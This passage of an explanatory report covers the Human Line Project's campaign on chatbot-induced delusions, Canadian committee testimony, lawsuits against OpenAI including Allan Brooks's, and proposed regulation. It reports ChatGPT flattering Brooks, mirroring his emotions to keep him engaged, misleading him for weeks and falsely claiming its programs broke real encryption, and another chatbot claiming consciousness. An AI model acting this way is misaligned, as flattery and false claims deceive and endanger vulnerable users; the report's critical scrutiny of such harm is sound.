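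Brisson was more specific on 26 January 2026, when he testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He made most of his requests in answer to members' questions, so they are closer to a list of priorities than a finished policy.

### What Brisson asked for

Brisson wants companies to study a model before they release it. He argued that drug makers test on rats before they test on people, whereas OpenAI had tested its model on 800 million users.

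Testimony to the committee from another witness, Steven Adler, suggested that even cheap tests would help. Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, said the company had publicly made it a priority that ChatGPT should not simply reinforce whatever users told it, but had not tested for this before the trouble in spring 2025. Such tests were well known, and he had run them himself for less than a dollar. Adler had left OpenAI at the end of 2024, so he did not see firsthand what it tested that spring.

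A test like Adler's can identify a sycophantic model, but it is much harder to find out in advance how many people the model will harm. If one user in 10,000 would develop a delusion, a trial with 3,000 volunteers would have about a three-in-four chance of producing no cases. Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them and sometimes withdraw one.

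Brisson suggested something similar for chatbots. Now that the effects are known, he said, it would be possible to "take the model off the market". He didn't say which model he meant or who should have the power to withdraw it. OpenAI had already voluntarily withdrawn its fawning update of April 2025.

He also thinks users know too little about the chatbots they use. He told the committee that people trust a chatbot as they would a doctor, and that nothing warns them that it will "hallucinate 28.4% of the time", or present false statements as fact, or that its training leads it to tell people what they want to hear. He gave no source for the percentage, and no single rate could hold for every model and every kind of question. ChatGPT does carry a general warning that it can make mistakes, which is visible in a photograph of a screen printed by The Hustle.

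But part of Brisson's complaint is still valid, because telling users that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't warn them about flattery. A better warning still might not have protected Brooks, who already had doubts and kept taking them to ChatGPT.

When a member asked about transparency, Brisson said that companies should show the limits of their systems and admit what they do not yet understand. Company representatives speak confidently about safeguards, he said, while the people who build the models say they don't fully know what is going on inside them. Adler's version would be easier to enforce. He wanted companies to report which risks they had considered, how they had tested for them and what they found, and he would accept reports to a regulator if companies didn't want to publish them.

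Brisson also asked for research funding, which he said the project needed to study the real conversations it had, work it was doing with Princeton, Stanford and other universities. The project has an interest in this request, since its cases would be among those studied. The request was still reasonable, because most of what anyone knew about AI delusions in January 2026 came from news stories and individual cases.

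Finally, he told members that the risks were not limited to children or vulnerable people. "This can happen to anyone," he said. Much of the hearing's discussion of chatbots concerned teenagers, and one member asked about an American bill, the GUARD Act, that would ban AI companions for minors. Such a law would not have protected Brooks, who was in his late forties, or Brisson's relative, who is in his fifties. The project's cases show that adults report serious harm, though they can't establish that everyone is at equal risk.

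Brisson was less definite when asked whether Canada needed a separate AI law or stronger versions of its existing laws. He said starting from scratch would be extremely hard and nobody could know where the technology would be in three to five years. Adler and the third witness, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, both said AI needed its own law.

### Courts first, then rules

Brisson doesn't expect companies to make these changes voluntarily. He told the committee that they are in a race, that they "are moving fast and breaking things", and that they are breaking people's mental state. Adler also blamed competition, saying that a company that does thorough safety work risks falling behind one that doesn't.

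The project therefore plans to put pressure on companies from outside. As Patriquin describes it, the staff document the harm chatbots cause, lawsuits over that harm force the first changes, and governments eventually require them. Brisson told the committee that Canadians can take part by suing the American companies in the United States.

He compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which he said ignored the reports about smoking and responded only "when it started hurting their pockets". He had thought of cigarettes from the beginning. He told The Hustle that his first reaction to his relative's illness was that "this is the next mass tort", a type of litigation where many people sue over harm from the same product.

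The comparison is fair as a point about incentives, but the project's cases are much weaker evidence than the studies that compared lung cancer in smokers and non-smokers.

Lawsuits could also produce some of the disclosure that Brisson wants, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents and question its staff under oath. In a November 2025 court petition, lawyers for Brooks and other plaintiffs said they expected to collect terabytes of records and question at least 20 OpenAI employees. They also expected protective orders, which can keep such material confidential. A settlement could end a case before any of it came out at trial, so Brooks could receive money without the public learning much.

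On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations echo those in a case that Meta settled in August. This is roughly the direction Brisson predicted, but their article doesn't connect the states' suits to the Human Line Project.

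### Brooks's lawsuit

In March 2025, before he found Brooks, Brisson wrote to Meetali Jain, a lawyer who runs the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), a non-profit in Washington, D.C. Jain was already suing the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She told Patriquin that Brisson "seemed sincere" but that it took them a while to work out how to collaborate. The Human Line Project later referred people to her, including Brooks.

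On 6 November 2025, Jain's organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four came from the families of people who had died, and the other three from Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who sued over harm to themselves. The petition accompanying a court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, 2026) describes Brooks's injury as "AI-related delusional disorder", which is the lawyers' phrase and not an established diagnosis.

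Brooks alleges that the GPT-4o model he used was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn him about it. His lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, says the cause was a design that kept track of past conversations, mirrored his emotions and flattered him to keep him talking. It also says OpenAI rushed the model to market without meaningful safety testing. According to the summary, Brooks spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days, withdrew from his family and suffered severe damage to his reputation. That would average over 14 hours a day, and Milton reports he kept his recruiting job throughout, so the total may include time when the conversation was open but idle.

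Brooks makes three kinds of legal claim against OpenAI. Under strict product liability, he has to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that OpenAI was careless. To prove negligence, he does have to show carelessness. He also claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices.

OpenAI's main reply in the California litigation is that ChatGPT is a service. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI has argued in court filings that the stricter standards of product liability law therefore don't apply. The plaintiffs answer that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects. If OpenAI wins this argument, which is separate from whether ChatGPT made Brooks ill, he could lose his strict liability claims and have to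 prove carelessness instead.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to group Brooks's suit with 11 others so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. Murphy put all the cases on hold until that judge was appointed. His order did not decide who was right, and grouped cases can still have separate trials.

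In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the group. Two are from adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT caused them to become psychotic. By 1 December there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Neither report on the litigation from that day mentions a verdict, and Brooks's allegations remain unproven.

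### Employee and plaintiff

Brooks works for the Human Line Project, which wants lawsuits to change the AI industry, and he has brought one himself. If he wins, he could receive damages, and the victory would also help the project's campaign. No published account mentions a payment to the project for referring him or anyone else.

The New York Times had Brooks's full transcript and published his story before he joined the project's staff and three months before he sued OpenAI. A reader can therefore trust the basic account of his conversations without relying on anything he has said as a plaintiff. His interest in the case calls for more caution about claims that the transcript can't settle, such as how much of the damage to his life ChatGPT caused, or what OpenAI intended.

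Brooks's published requests are also much more general than Brisson's. He told The New York Times that he wanted AI companies to stop their chatbots from behaving as ChatGPT had with him, which leaves open how they should do it. The detailed criticisms of memory, flattery and testing are in documents his lawyers wrote. A plaintiff has good reason to leave such details to lawyers, so his silence on them doesn't mean he disagrees.

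The Hustle quotes Brooks as saying "I demanded accountability", but he was describing what he said to ChatGPT when his delusion collapsed. By his account, it replied that it was built like a rocket ship with "no return button" and that its top priority was keeping users engaged. This reply is poor evidence of OpenAI's aims, because the chatbot had just spent three weeks misleading him and had no special knowledge of the company's plans.

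### Advice from the researchers

Three researchers made more detailed recommendations to a Canadian Senate committee on 15 April 2026. Jared Moore of Stanford, who led the study of 19 people's chat logs, appeared with the psychiatrist Eric Lin and the psychologist Desmond Ong. Their statement, *Canada Policy Testimony* (Moore, Lin and Ong, 2026), gives their own views, not the project's.

They want regulations to make companies reduce sycophancy and discourage parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to something that can't return them. They would also restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as sentient or as having emotions or extraordinary abilities. Companies would have to publish their safety evaluation results and their procedures for users in crisis, or a trusted outside body could evaluate the chatbots.

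The researchers agree with Brisson that adults need protection too. Everyone in their study who had come to harm was an adult, and they asked for rules that protect "all people, not just minors".

Brisson told the House committee that users need to know about sycophancy, while the researchers want companies to reduce it. The researchers' approach looks stronger, because a warning relies on the user's judgement, which may be failing. But it would be harder to write into law, because a regulator would have to decide when encouragement becomes flattery, and a chatbot that contradicted everyone would also be useless.

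A ban on claims of sentience would apply to the chatbot that told Brisson's relative it was conscious. It would have helped Brooks less, because his delusion was about mathematics. The restriction on claiming extraordinary abilities is more relevant to his case, since ChatGPT told him its programs had defeated real encryption.

### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in the House of Commons in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", according to Lethbridge News Now's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026), a Canadian Press report. The companies would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have crisis procedures for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

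Those procedures might not have applied to Brooks, because he was trying to prevent a disaster. A system that looked for threats of suicide or violence could easily have missed him. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that the government would need to go further on sycophancy because it can be dangerous for people with delusions.

The article's other commentator, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founded AI Governance and Safety Canada and had testified to the House committee on the same day as Brisson. He called the bill an important first step if the details were right. Nobody from the Human Line Project comments in the article. The bill was still a proposal when the article appeared on 21 June. The government expected to need 18 months after approval to set up a new regulator, so even if Parliament had passed the bill that month, the regulator would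 not have been ready until the end of 2027.

### What the companies have changed

In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published a blog post about helping people in difficulty, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The Hustle reports that OpenAI has said it is working to understand and regulate how its chatbots respond to mental health crises.

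However, a safeguard protects people only if the company uses it. At the House committee, a member named Cooper cited OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Adler, who had helped create the tool, called it useful but said that companies like to talk about what their safeguards can do, which differs from what they do in practice. An accurate detector of self-harm also might not recognise a delusion.

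ChatGPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude did well in Luke Nicholls's simulated conversations, which is some evidence that newer models behave better. Claude had failed The New York Times's test in 2025, so it has probably improved, though the two tests used different conversations. A good result in a simulation partly meets the researchers' request on sycophancy, but the public can't learn from it what either company tests before a release, which was Brisson's main concern.

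OpenAI and Google have partly met Brisson's request on research by helping to fund the Stanford-led study, but funding doesn't replace the companies' own records. Moore, Lin and Ong told the Senate committee that getting data from AI companies had been very difficult, so they had to ask users for their conversations, and only a few dozen had come forward. Without a broad sample of conversations, outside researchers can't check OpenAI's own estimate of how many users may be in crisis.
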